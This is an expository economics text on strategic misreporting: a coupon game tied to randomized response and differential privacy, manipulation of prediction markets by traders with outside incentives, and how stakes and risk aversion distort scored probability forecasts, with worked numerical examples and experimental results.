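The appendix to the journal version, Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan (2020), gives the same answers, but its squared-error payment is twice the one used here. With that payment, the probability of an honest request is (2 + ρ)/4, which reaches 1 at ρ = 2. Its logarithmic payment is on the same scale as the one used here.

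### When one type is more common

Now suppose 60% of customers have poor eyesight and 40% drive fast, with the same squared-error payments. If the coupon is worth $60, customers with poor eyesight ask for the matching coupon 89% of the time and fast drivers only 67% of the time. What is equal is the insurer's confidence. After either request, it gives an 80% probability to the matching type. (The appendix misprints the squared-error formulas for groups of unequal size, but its logarithmic formulas are right.)

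If the coupon is worth less than $20, everyone asks for the eyewear coupon, including the fast drivers, so the request doesn't reveal a customer's type. Suppose the coupon is worth $10 and the insurer would think the two types equally likely if a customer asked for the race coupon. A fast driver who asks for the eyewear coupon then gives up $10 but saves $11 on her payment. A customer with poor eyesight also asks for the eyewear coupon, because asking for the race coupon would save her only $9 on her payment, less than the $10 she would give up.

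### When offering the coupon pays

Without a coupon, the insurer can only report how common the types are, and it earns $76 per customer in this example. It earns $84 with the $60 coupon, but if the coupon is worth less than $20, every request is the same and it still earns $76. Chen and colleagues prove that the insurer gains only if ρ exceeds G′(D₀), where D₀ is the share of the more common type. If the types are equally common, G′(D₀) is zero, so any coupon of positive value raises the insurer's earnings.

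The insurer may still gain little. With equally common types, a $20 coupon raises its earnings from $75 to $76. Chen and colleagues assume that the coupon costs the insurer nothing, which might be true if the eyewear store and the racetrack supplied the coupons as advertising. If the insurer had to pay what the coupon is worth to a customer who wants it, it would always lose money on the coupon. This is because the generator is convex, so the insurer's gain is at most ρ times the change in its belief, which is at most one half.

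The customer benefits more than the insurer does. She gets a $20 coupon 60% of the time, which is worth $12 on average, and her average payment rises by only $1, so she is $11 better off than with no offer. If she could not lie, she would pay $100 instead of $75 and get only a $20 coupon in return.

### Randomized response and differential privacy

Customers who are honest with a fixed probability behave like people answering a survey that uses randomized response, a method the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to protect privacy when asking embarrassing questions. In a simple version, a random device privately tells each person to answer truthfully with probability 75% and to give the opposite answer otherwise. If 35% of people say yes, the surveyor can calculate that the true share is about 20%. But one person's yes raises the probability that their true answer is yes only from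 20% to about 43%, and they can say the device told them to give the opposite answer. According to *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018), Google's Chrome browser uses a tool based on this idea to detect security problems.

Differential privacy measures how much protection such a method gives. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data can never make any result more than e^ε times as likely. In the survey, someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. By Bayes' rule, a person's response can change an observer's odds that their true answer is yes by at most a factor of three.

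In the Coupon Game with equally common types and logarithmic payments, the odds of an honest request are e^ρ, so ε equals ρ and the customer gives up privacy in proportion to the coupon's value. Under squared-error payments, ε is ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The customer randomises because neither request is better for her, not because a surveyor tells her to.

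The resemblance is weaker when one type is more common. In randomized response, everyone is truthful with the same probability, but in the example with 60% and 40%, the probabilities were 89% and 67%. The privacy loss is also larger than the insurer's final belief suggests. The insurer ends up 80% confident, which means odds of 4 to 1, but a fast driver is six times as likely as a customer with poor eyesight to ask for the race, so ε is ln 6 by the standard definition, not ln 4.

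Chen and colleagues designed the game to test a shortcut in earlier research. Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth had modelled people who care about privacy by assuming that they lose a fixed amount, v, for each unit of ε. If the two types are equally common and the coupon is worth more than 4v, such a person asks for the matching coupon with probability

½(1 + √(1 − 4v/ρ)).

With v = $10 and a $100 coupon, this is about 89%. It never reaches 100%, because certainty would mean an infinite ε. Critics of this model pointed out that ε is an upper limit on what an observer can learn, so the real loss may be much smaller. The Coupon Game replaces the assumed loss with an actual payment, and the results then depend on that payment. With the squared-error score, a valuable enough coupon ends the randomising.

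Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar showed that people also have little to gain by lying to a differentially private mechanism, because one person's report barely changes the outcome. If a person's benefit is always between $0 and $100 and ε is 0.01, a lie can raise or lower that benefit by at most about $1 on average. Because lying also loses them so little, the mechanism gives people little reason to be honest unless it adds some other incentive.

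### A fixed payment for a correct guess

In the second version of the game, the insurer names one type, and the customer pays a fixed amount, say $100, if the insurer is right. Suppose again that 60% of customers have poor eyesight and value the eyewear coupon at $20, while fast drivers value the race coupon at $50. Fast drivers then always ask for the race coupon. Customers with poor eyesight ask for the eyewear coupon one third of the time and the race coupon otherwise.

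Half of the race requests therefore come from each type, so the insurer can do no better than a coin toss when it guesses who sent one. In equilibrium it guesses "fast driver" after 20% of race requests. A customer with poor eyesight then loses $80 on average whether she is honest or lies. If she is honest, she pays $100 and gets a $20 coupon. If she lies, she pays the $100 only when the insurer guesses her type correctly, which happens 80% of the time.

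Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the two coupon values differ, at least one type always makes the same request. The insurer can make customers indifferent only by adjusting its guess after a request for the rarer type's coupon, and no single adjustment can make both types indifferent when their coupon values differ. If the eyewear coupon were the more valuable one and the race coupon were worth less than $100 to fast drivers, both types would always request the eyewear coupon.

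The insurer gains nothing from offering the coupons unless both are worth at least $100. Without the offer, it would guess "poor eyesight" every time and be right 60% of the time. If either coupon is worth less than $100, it is still right 60% of the time, because no request makes a different guess more likely to be right.

Requests can look random even if no customer chooses at random. Suppose the values customers place on the matching coupon are spread evenly between $0 and $100 for both types. In equilibrium, customers who value it at more than $40 are honest and the rest lie. The insurer can't see these values, so from its perspective each customer is honest with probability 60%, as in randomized response. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains why people describe an illness truthfully to a doctor but hide it from strangers. A patient gains a lot by telling a doctor, but gains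 little and may lose a lot by telling anyone else.

### An insurer that can decline to guess

In the third version, the insurer may decline to guess, and it must compensate the customer if it guesses wrong. Suppose that the types are equally common, that a correct guess earns the insurer $50, and that a wrong one costs it $100. Without a coupon, the insurer would lose $25 on average by guessing, so it declines.

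If the coupon is worth less than $150, customers of both types are honest exactly two thirds of the time, which is randomized response with an ε of ln 2. At that rate, the insurer expects to earn nothing by guessing that the request is honest, so it is willing to guess sometimes and decline otherwise.

While the coupon is worth less than $150, its value doesn't affect how often customers are honest. If the value rises from $30 to $60, customers are still honest two thirds of the time, but the insurer guesses after 40% of requests instead of 20%, which cancels the extra reason to be honest. The insurer earns nothing on average in this range. Once the coupon is worth more than $150, every customer is honest and the insurer earns $50 from each of them.

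Chen and colleagues say it took several attempts to find a game that produces randomized response, and even this one does so only when the payments and group sizes satisfy a particular equation, as they do in the example. People who lose a fixed amount per unit of ε would give up more privacy as the coupon became more valuable, and Chen and colleagues concede that none of their games fully reproduces this behaviour. They also leave open what happens with three or more types, where there are many ways to add the same amount of privacy.

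### Later work on hiding from an observer

Few researchers have followed up the game directly. A university page for the article by Chen and colleagues lists four citations in the Scopus database. *Privacy signaling games with binary alphabets* (2021) studies a related problem, in which a sender wants to share one piece of information and hide another that is correlated with it. For some prior probabilities, that game has no equilibrium in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's.

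*Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) uses randomized response to keep an adversary's decision unchanged. In its example, the adversary ignores the published answer if the chance of flipping it is at least 3/13, or about 23%. Flipping at exactly that rate gives an honest analyst as much information as possible without helping the adversary. A designer sets this rate, whereas customers facing an insurer that can decline to guess reach a similar point through their own choices, where guessing is worth no more to the insurer than declining.

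Often only one type of person has something to hide. In *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents*, Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues (2024) study a seller who charges more to customers who seem willing to pay more. Suppose half of the buyers value a product at $100 and half at $40, and the seller can see their past purchases. A buyer in the first group can pass for one in the second by first buying something cheaper that she likes less, which leaves her $10 worse off. If the seller always looks at past purchases, these buyers disguise themselves two thirds of the time. If they did so any more often, the seller would earn more by charging everyone $100.

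The seller can do better by promising to look less often. If it checks only one buyer in six, a disguise saves a buyer $10 on average (one sixth of $60), which is what the disguise costs, so buyers have no reason to use one. The seller then earns about $53.30 per buyer, compared with $50 if it never looks. If it always looks, it earns $50 minus any losses the disguises cause, such as the lost sale of a more expensive item. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also show that a seller who can't make a binding promise can earn almost as much over many rounds by building a reputation for rarely looking.

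## What happens in a prediction market when a trader gains from the price?

Trading in a prediction market can reveal what a trader knows, because everyone sees the price move and can draw conclusions from it. Some traders would rather hide what they know until they can profit from it. Others want a high price whatever they know. In 2005 and 2006, for example, GE Energy let employees trade shares in ideas for new technology, and gave research funding to the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days. Anyone whose own idea was in the running had a reason to buy shares in it, even if she thought it was a poor one. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, mention this market as one where little is known about how the funding decision affects the traders.

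### How a market scoring rule pays traders

In many prediction markets, buyers trade with sellers. In Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, they trade with an automated market maker instead. The market displays a probability and anyone can change it. As in Hanson's decision markets, each trader is paid the change in score. If the outcome is x, moving the probability from r to r′ earns her

S(r′,x) − S(r,x),

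where S is a proper scoring rule. She has no control over the second term, so her best r′ is the probability she believes.

Suppose the market uses the logarithmic score with a weight of $100, the market's probability is 50%, and Alice believes it should be 60%. If she moves it to 60%, she gains $18.23 if the event happens and loses $22.31 if it doesn't, so her expected gain is $2.01 if her belief is right. This is the same as paying $22.31 for about 40.5 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. If Bob then raises the probability to 80%, he gains $28.77 if the event happens and loses $69.31 if it doesn't.

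The sponsor pays only for the difference between the first probability and the last, because each trader in effect pays off the one before (Hanson 2007, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*). Here the sponsor pays $47 if the event happens. With a starting probability of 50%, the sponsor can't lose more than $69.31, however many people trade.

The argument for honesty assumes that each trade is the trader's last. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) study what happens when traders think ahead. Suppose a market takes bets on whether two coins have both landed heads, and Alice has seen one coin and Bob the other. The probability starts at 25%. If Alice trades first and honestly, she moves it to 50% or to zero and earns about $22 on average. Bob then knows both results and earns about $35 on average by trading on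 them. If Alice can also trade after Bob, she earns more by skipping her first turn. Bob then earns the $22 by trading on his own coin, and she earns the $35 by trading last, provided he doesn't infer anything about her coin from her not trading.

The effect of trading order is less clear-cut when traders have overlapping evidence, such as two tests of the same oil field. The first trader then earns at least as much on average as the second, because the price already reflects part of what the second trader knows.

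### Profiting from someone else's mistake

Alice may also want to hide information in one market to use it in another. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami modelled this in 2010 with two markets on related events. Alice trades in the first market, and Bob watches and then trades in the second, where Alice trades last.

*Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller, 2010) illustrates the conflict with four equally likely outcomes. Each trader's information rules out two of them. Suppose a company will build a factory at one of four sites. Alice knows whether it will be in the north or the south, and Bob knows whether it will be in the east or the west. The market on the site uses a $100 logarithmic score. If this is the only market, Bob raises the probability of the correct site from 25% to 50%, Alice then raises it to 100%, and each earns $69.

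Suppose there is also an earlier market on whether the factory will be in the north or the south, with a score weight of $80. If Alice tells the truth there, she earns $55. But Bob then knows the right site, moves its price from 25% to 100% in the second market, and earns $139, leaving nothing for her in that market. If she instead leaves the first market at 50%, she earns nothing there and $69 in the second. In equilibrium she stays silent, and the first market gains no information.

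If the first market had a weight of $120, Alice would earn $83 by being honest, and she would reveal everything she knows. Dimitrov and Sami define the limiting ratio as the largest ratio of the second market's weight to the first's at which she is still honest. It is 1 in this example, so she stops being honest once the second weight exceeds the first. It is infinite if what she reveals in the first market is useless in the second. In less extreme cases she may choose her report partly at random, so that Bob learns something but not everything. Dimitrov and Sami also prove that each trader's average earnings are the same in every equilibrium.

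The price in the second market still reflects everyone's information, as long as each possible piece of news would lead Bob to a different forecast. Alice can then work out what he knows from his trade, and she has no later trade that would benefit from hiding what she knows. So the loss falls only on people who relied on the first market.

### When an outside payoff rises with the final price

Chen, Gao and colleagues study a trader with a more direct interest in the price. In their example, a US health agency uses a market's final probability of a widespread flu to decide how much vaccine to buy. Alice trades for a vaccine maker, which sells more if that probability is high, and everyone knows about her interest. She trades first, followed by Bob, who has no outside interest. Each has either good news, meaning evidence that a widespread flu is more likely, or bad news, meaning evidence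 that it is less likely.

Bob trades last and cares only about his score, so he reports what he believes. His belief depends on his own news and on what he infers about the earlier trader's news. Chen and colleagues work through a case with the following probabilities.

| Alice's news | Probability given her news alone | Final price if Bob's news is good | Final price if Bob's news is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
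| Good | 0.64 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0 |

The last two columns assume that Bob knows what Alice knows. His news is good 60% of the time, whatever hers is. Suppose the market uses a $100 logarithmic score and the vaccine maker earns $100 times the final price. Convincing Bob that Alice's news is good raises the final price by 0.1, whether his own news is good or bad, so it is worth $10 to Alice.

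If Bob expected honest reports, an Alice with bad news could report 0.64 instead of 0.54. This would lower her expected score by $2.10 but raise the vaccine maker's income by $10, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. But if Bob learns to distrust a report of 0.64, an Alice with good news also loses, and she may be willing to accept a lower expected score to distinguish herself from an Alice with bad news.

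She can do so because the same exaggeration is cheaper for her.

| Report | Score loss if her news is good | Score loss if her news is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | $0 | $2.10 |
| 0.70 | $0.83 | $5.65 |
| 0.747 | $2.80 | $10 |
| 0.827 | $10 | $22 |

If Alice has bad news, she would pay up to $10 to have it taken for good news, so she would never report above 0.747. If she reports 0.747 when her news is good and 0.54 when it is bad, Bob can tell which she has, and she wouldn't gain in either case by making the other report. Overstating good news costs her $2.80, which Bob earns as extra profit when he moves the price back. The final price is the same as if she had reported honestly.

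This is a separating equilibrium. To state the general condition, let p₁ and p₀ be Alice's beliefs after good and bad news, and let Y₁ and Y₀ be the highest reports she would make in each case if that persuaded Bob that her news was good. They solve

D(p₁,Y₁) = her expected outside gain from being believed, given good news,

D(p₀,Y₀) = her expected outside gain from being believed, given bad news,

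where D is the score loss. Under the logarithmic score, a separating equilibrium exists exactly when Y₁ ≥ Y₀. Here Y₁ is 0.827 and Y₀ is 0.747. With good news, Alice then reports whichever is higher, Y₀ or her honest belief.

So if the interest is small enough, Alice doesn't have to exaggerate. Suppose the vaccine maker earns at most $21 times the final price. Being believed is then worth at most $2.10, which is what it costs Alice to report 0.64 when she has bad news. She gains nothing by doing so, and can report honestly whether her news is good or bad. As with other forecasters who can hold only a few beliefs, the gap between her two possible beliefs makes this possible.

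Separation is also possible when the trader's interest in the price is very large. Chen and colleagues prove that Y₁ is always above Y₀ if the two traders' news is independent, as it is here. If the vaccine maker earned $1,000 times the final price, an Alice with good news would have to report about 0.974, at a cost of about $67, to secure a gain of $100. This relies on the logarithmic score, which puts no upper limit on the loss from exaggerating. Under a $100 Brier score, an Alice with bad news can lose at most $21.16 by overstating, even if she reports 1. If being believed is worth more than that, no report is high enough for an Alice with good news to prove that her news is good.

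Chen and colleagues map many of their separating equilibria onto those in Michael Spence's model of education. In Spence's model, able workers study to prove their ability, even if they learn nothing useful, because studying is easier for them than for others.

### When no report is convincing enough

If the traders' news is related, Alice can have a stronger incentive to convince Bob that her news is good when it is bad than when it is good. Chen and colleagues construct such a case. In one version, Alice thinks the event has a probability of 0.2 after good news and 0.1 after bad news. Her news and Bob's usually differ, so when hers is bad, his is good 90% of the time. If Bob has good news, the final price is 1 if he thinks hers is good too, but only 0.11 if he thinks it is bad.

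With the original $100 weights, being believed is worth about $81 on average to Alice when her news is bad, but only $19 when it is good. She would report as high as 0.71 to be believed if her news were bad, but no higher than 0.50 if it were good. No separating equilibrium exists, because Alice with bad news would copy any report that Alice with good news is willing to make.

Even when separation is possible, the traders may instead settle on a pooling equilibrium. In the first example, Alice can report 0.64 whatever her news, while Bob takes any other report as a sign of bad news. Her news is good 90% of the time, so when Bob sees 0.64 he puts a 90% probability on good news. His final price is then 0.99 or 0.09, depending on his own news. The price is too high by 0.09 whenever Alice's news is bad.

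There are also many separating equilibria. Alice could report anything from 0.747 to 0.827 after good news, if Bob expects it. Chen and colleagues argue for 0.747, because it costs her the least and because she would never report it after bad news, so Bob has no good reason to suspect bad news when he sees it. They also show that Alice does better on average with this equilibrium than with many of the pooling equilibria, though this depends on the report at which she pools. In their example, her outside income minus her score loss averages about $60.50 if she separates at 0.747 and about $59.40 if she pools at 0.50. Pooling at 0.64 is better for her than either. It leaves her with an average of $63 after good news and $60.90 after bad news, compared with $61.20 and $54 if she separates.

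Bob could still undo that arrangement by reasoning more carefully. Suppose Alice reports 0.67 instead of the expected 0.64. If her news were bad, she would end up with less than $60.90 even if Bob believed her, but if it were good, she would end up with $63.80 and be better off. If Bob reasons this way, he should conclude that her news is good, which gives her a reason to report 0.67 when it is.

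The agency also needs someone like Bob to trade after Alice. If she trades last, nobody interprets her report, and her outside income is just a bonus for reporting a high probability. With these weights, her best report is the square root of her belief. If the earlier trades have shown her that the true probability is 0.1, the agency sees a final price of 0.32.

### When nobody knows whether a trader has an interest

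So far everyone has known that Alice works for a vaccine maker. Suppose instead that Bob knows only how likely she is to have an outside interest. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, the shorter conference version by Chen, Gao and colleagues, builds this uncertainty into the model from the start, giving Alice four types, defined by her news and by whether she has an interest.

If Alice has good news and no interest in the final price, she reports 0.64. She has no reason to pay $2.80 for Bob's trust, because the final price is of no value to her. But if Bob believed that report, an Alice with bad news and an interest in the price could send it too, losing $2.10 and gaining $10. Bob therefore can't treat a report of 0.64 as proof of good news, and full revelation is impossible whenever the interest is large enough to make the imitation worthwhile. In this example, the interest must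 be worth more than $21 times the final price.

A trader's interest in the price can thus do less damage when others know about it than when they only suspect it. If everyone knows Alice is biased, she can make herself credible by exaggerating, but only if she would do so whenever she had good news.

The loss in the theorem can be small. Suppose one Alice in five has an interest in the price, and every Alice reports 0.64 except those with bad news and no interest. A report of 0.64 then comes from an Alice with good news about 98% of the time, and the final price is off by less than 0.005. When an interested Alice has bad news, the final price is too high by almost 0.1. The average error is small because bad news is rare and few traders have an interest, and it would be larger if either were more common.

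Hanson and Oprea (2009) reach a more optimistic conclusion from a different model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. Their manipulator wants the price to be near some target that other traders don't know. Those traders correct for the target they expect on average, so the average target has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average. A manipulator who pushes the price away from what the evidence supports loses money to better-informed traders, which gives other traders more reason to find out the truth.

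The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues give each trader a fixed piece of news, so Bob cannot learn more, however much he would profit from it. Hanson and Oprea let traders decide whether to become informed. Hanson and Oprea's result is therefore more likely to apply to an election, which anyone can research, than to a fact that only Alice's company knows.

A market could also limit how much each person trades. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) reviews a proposal by Huang and Shoham to do this. But such a limit restrains honest traders too. If nobody could move the flu price by more than five percentage points, Bob couldn't lower it from 0.747 to 0.1 when his news was bad.

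### Laboratory experiments

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published the best-known laboratory test in 2006. Subjects with different information about an asset's value traded it with one another. In one treatment, half of them also received a payment that rose with the median trading price, so they wanted a high price whatever they knew about the asset's value. All the subjects knew that some traders had this incentive, but not which ones.

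The manipulators tried to raise the price. The other traders responded by accepting trades at lower prices, and the manipulation did not make the market less accurate. Half the traders were biased, so this result is stronger than the theory would suggest.

Chen and colleagues suggest that two features of the experiment explain why its results differ from theirs. The manipulators' payment depended on prices throughout the session, whereas Alice's depends only on the last price. The manipulators were also anonymous, so none of them could have earned trust by making a costly trade. Anonymity explains why the experiment didn't produce a separating equilibrium, but not why prices stayed accurate. A likelier reason for the accuracy is that the other subjects knew which way the manipulators were pushing and had many chances to trade against them.

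The outcome also depends on how much money the manipulators can spend and how willing they are to lose it. In the laboratory, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*) found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could mislead the people relying on it.

### Election markets

Politicians have long bet on themselves to make their chances look better. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) study such attempts in three US election markets: a Wall Street market that ran from 1880 to 1944, the Iowa Electronic Markets, which opened in 1988, and TradeSports, which opened in 2001. They also placed their own bets in the Iowa market on the 2000 presidential election, without basing them on any information. In all three markets, they found that large uninformed trades moved the price at first, but that it soon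 returned close to its old level.

Their own experiment was small, with 15 bets in two closely related markets. In the historical cases, nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation. If a party buys its own contracts after a good speech, the price may rise because of the purchases or because of the speech.

The same doubt applies to the 1999 Berlin state election, when a party emailed its members, urging them to buy its contracts in an election market. Newspapers were reporting the market's prices, and the party hoped a higher price would win it votes. According to Chen and colleagues, who describe a study of the episode by Hansen and others, the price rose only temporarily.

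A trader's motive is sometimes unclear. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined every trade over two years in a market on the 2012 US presidential election on the exchange Intrade. Researchers have since cited the case as an apparent attempt at manipulation. But someone who keeps buying contracts on a losing candidate may want to move the price or may simply be too optimistic, and the trades can look the same.

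### A field experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, supplied the missing comparison by choosing at random which prices to move. They used Manifold, a website with thousands of markets on topics such as politics, war, sport and AI. Its users traded in a currency that they couldn't turn back into cash but could donate to charity at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers placed bets that raised the probability by five percentage points in some markets and lowered it by five in others, and they left a third group alone. The experiment covered 817 markets in all, and included only those where the move would cost no more than 200 units, or $2.

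The bets opened a ten-point gap between prices in the markets they pushed up and prices in those they pushed down. The gap would have disappeared if the other traders had fully corrected the prices.

| Time after the bets | Remaining gap, in percentage points | Share of the move undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. Someone who bet $2 could therefore expect to move the price by almost three points for that long, which would be cheap for anyone who stood to gain even modestly from the change.

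Traders reversed the price move faster in markets with more traders. After a week, they had undone 33% of it in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, they had undone 37%. The figure was 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23% for the others, although this difference could be due to chance. Traders who can look up another estimate have less reason to treat the market price as evidence.

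These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders when the bets took place, and people might be more careful with their own money. When Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi ran a second experiment, from December 2024 to February 2025. They moved 110 of these markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Traders again pushed the prices back, but on average the markets that Rasooly and Rozzi had moved up stayed above those they had moved down throughout the week or so of tracking. Manifold then closed the cash markets.

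### Why the results differ

If everyone in a market is certain of the right price, a manipulator who moves the price away from it gives other traders a riskless profit, and they will trade until the price returns to where it was. On a real exchange, several things can stop these traders from correcting the price.

One reason manipulation can last is that traders learn from prices. Someone who sees a probability rise from 50% to 55% may suppose, usually sensibly, that the buyer knew something. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market in which traders can revise their beliefs towards the current price. If traders trust the price completely, they undo none of the manipulation. The size of the push probably matters too, because a rise of five points looks like a response to ordinary news, and a rise of forty might have made people suspicious.

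Traders also have limited money and don't like risk. In the same simulation, 11 traders with widely different beliefs undid only about 40% of a five-point move, even when they learned nothing from the price. In Chen and colleagues' model, Bob moves the price all the way to his belief, however much he might lose.

Traders in the laboratory experiment knew that half of the people around them wanted a higher price, whereas those in the field experiment on Manifold had no particular reason to suspect a given trade and no way to know which direction to correct for it. Racetrack bettors were in a similar position when the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on horses he had chosen at random, but the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. This may be partly because Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes. Bettors who see races every day may also agree more closely on what the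 odds should be.

A decision maker still has to judge how far to trust a particular price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied this with subjects who played managers and chose a policy after seeing market prices. When there were manipulators in the market, the managers underused the information that prices still contained. They also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but nobody was manipulating the price.

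## Does a stake in the event itself distort the report?

The ski-resort owner's stake in snow gives her a reason to misreport only if she dislikes risk, because she would then want to use the forecast as insurance.

Suppose the forecaster thinks the probability of snow is 0.5. Her forecast pays her $100 × (1 − squared error), and the resort earns her another $100 if it snows. Assume that she has no other money and that her utility is logarithmic, which means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she has twice as much money.

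An honest report leaves her with $175 if it snows and $75 if it doesn't. Her best report is about 0.36, which leaves her with about $159 if it snows and $87 if it doesn't. The lower report reduces her average by about $2, but it gives her more money when it doesn't snow, which is when she needs it most. The honest report is worth as much to her as a guaranteed $114.60, and the lower one as much as a guaranteed $117.70.

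For any smooth, strictly proper score, a slightly higher report raises the payment for "yes" in proportion to 1 − r and lowers the payment for "no" in proportion to r. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, use this to find the best report of someone who dislikes risk. Their condition can be written in terms of odds:

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(W₁)/u′(W₀).

Here W₁ is her total money if the event happens, W₀ is her total if it doesn't, and u′ is the value to her of one more dollar. Someone who cares only about expected money values every dollar equally, so the last fraction is 1 and the report is honest. A gain from the event makes the fraction smaller and lowers the report, while a loss does the opposite, so a homeowner with no flood insurance would overstate the chance of a flood.

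Even without a stake in the event, a risk-averse forecaster moves her report towards 0.5, because the score pays her more in one outcome than in the other and this narrows the difference. The table gives her best reports under the same scoring rule and utility function.

| Belief | No stake | $50 if the event happens | $100 if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
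| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

A stake can improve a report by accident. At a belief of 0.25, the $50 stake lowers the report by exactly as much as the risk from the score itself raises it.

Armantier and Treich point out that everyone who trades with a market scoring rule has a stake in the event, because what they owe the previous trader depends on the outcome. Suppose a market uses a $100 Brier score and the price is 20%. The next trader, Bob, owes the previous trader $60 less if the event happens than if it doesn't. If he believes the probability is 50% and has $100 and logarithmic utility, he moves the price only to about 41%.

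### How large the stake is compared with her wealth

The owner's misreport would be much smaller if she had savings and took them into account. With $10,000 in the bank, her best report would be about 0.498. But if the resort earned her $10,000 from snow instead of $100, her best report with the same savings would be about 0.33.

Paying less for the forecast wouldn't remove the distortion caused by the larger stake. With a $1 score, the report is still about 0.33, because the stake alone determines how much an extra dollar is worth in each outcome. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) established that, as the payments shrink towards zero, the best report approaches the belief if the forecaster has no stake, but need not do so if the forecaster has a stake and is risk-averse.

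A larger score can outweigh the stake, but the risk in the score itself can still distort the report. With no savings, a $100 stake and a $1,000 score, the original owner would report 0.48 if she believed the probability was 0.5, but only 0.64 if she believed it was 0.75.

A stake in the event doesn't have to be financial. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) uses the example of a surgeon who gives an opinion on the outcome of an operation and worries about his reputation.

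### Why an unknown stake can hide a belief

A reader who knows the owner's utility and her stake can use the odds formula to recover her belief. But Karni and Safra (1995), in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*, showed that an experimenter who can't observe a person's stakes can't recover her beliefs from the rates at which she trades money between outcomes, even if the experimenter knows her utility function and can run several experiments.

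Two people with the same exponential utility illustrate the difficulty. Under exponential utility, adding the same sum to every outcome never changes a person's choice. Ann believes the chance of snow is 1/2, but she has a stake large enough that extra money is worth half as much to her if it snows. Beth believes the chance is 1/3 and has no stake. Consider a bet that pays a if it snows and b if it doesn't, and write u for Beth's utility. The bet is worth

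¼u(a) + ½u(b) to Ann, and ⅓u(a) + ⅔u(b) to Beth.

Ann's figure is always three quarters of Beth's, so they rank all such bets in the same order. An experimenter therefore can't tell Ann from Beth by their choices among these bets, however large the sums.

A forecaster's choices may reveal more under other utility functions. If she had logarithmic utility, small bets would still fail to separate her beliefs from her stake, but large ones could. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) proposes inferring the person's existing stake from her choices before asking for her beliefs. It also proposes methods for people whose utility is bounded, presumably because any stake would then make little difference if the payments were extreme enough.

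### When she can also bet on the event

A forecaster who can place a bet chooses her own stake. Suppose the owner has no resort income but, along with her $100 score, has $50 that she can bet on snow at even odds. If she believes the probability of snow is anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, she does best by reporting exactly 0.5.

At those beliefs, she adjusts her bet until betting another dollar would no longer help her. The value of extra money in the two outcomes then balances at the bet's odds, so by the formula above, her reported odds equal the bet's odds. Within that range, a higher belief makes her bet more but doesn't change her report. Above 0.7, she has bet all her money, which gives her a $100 stake in snow. So with a belief of 0.75, she reports 0.54.

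Armantier and Treich prove this for all the standard proper scores. If a winning bet returns a profit of k dollars per dollar staked, the report stays at 1/(1 + k) over a range of beliefs, so a reader can't tell from it where in that range the forecaster's belief lies.

### An experiment with dice

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in 2009. For each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, the subjects chose from a table of 149 pairs of payments that followed a Brier score. The researchers knew the true probabilities, so they could measure the errors directly. They paid each subject for one event, drawn at random.

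In the control group, the score paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Two other groups also received a bonus if the event happened, about $4 in one group and $18 in the other. In a fourth group, the score paid ten times as much, up to slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary. A fifth group received a flat fee and chose as if these larger payments were real. Each group had 41 to 48 people.

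The researchers fitted a curve to each group's reports. For the simplest events, the curves imply the following.

| Group | Report when the truth is 25% | Report when the truth is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 31% | 84% |
| $4 stake | 32% | 79% |
| $18 stake | 32% | 74% |
| Score ten times as large | 43% | 67% |
| Flat fee | 27% | 88% |

The stakes lowered reports of likely events, as the theory predicts, and the larger stake lowered them more. But the effect was smaller than predicted. With the $18 stake, a risk-averse subject should have understated every probability, but the subjects still overstated low probabilities.

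Paying ten times as much made the reports worse. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) shows that a larger score pulls people's reports closer to one half if they become more averse to risking a given share of their payment as the payment grows. A designer who raises the score to outweigh a side payoff could therefore reduce the distortion from that payoff but also push reports toward one half.

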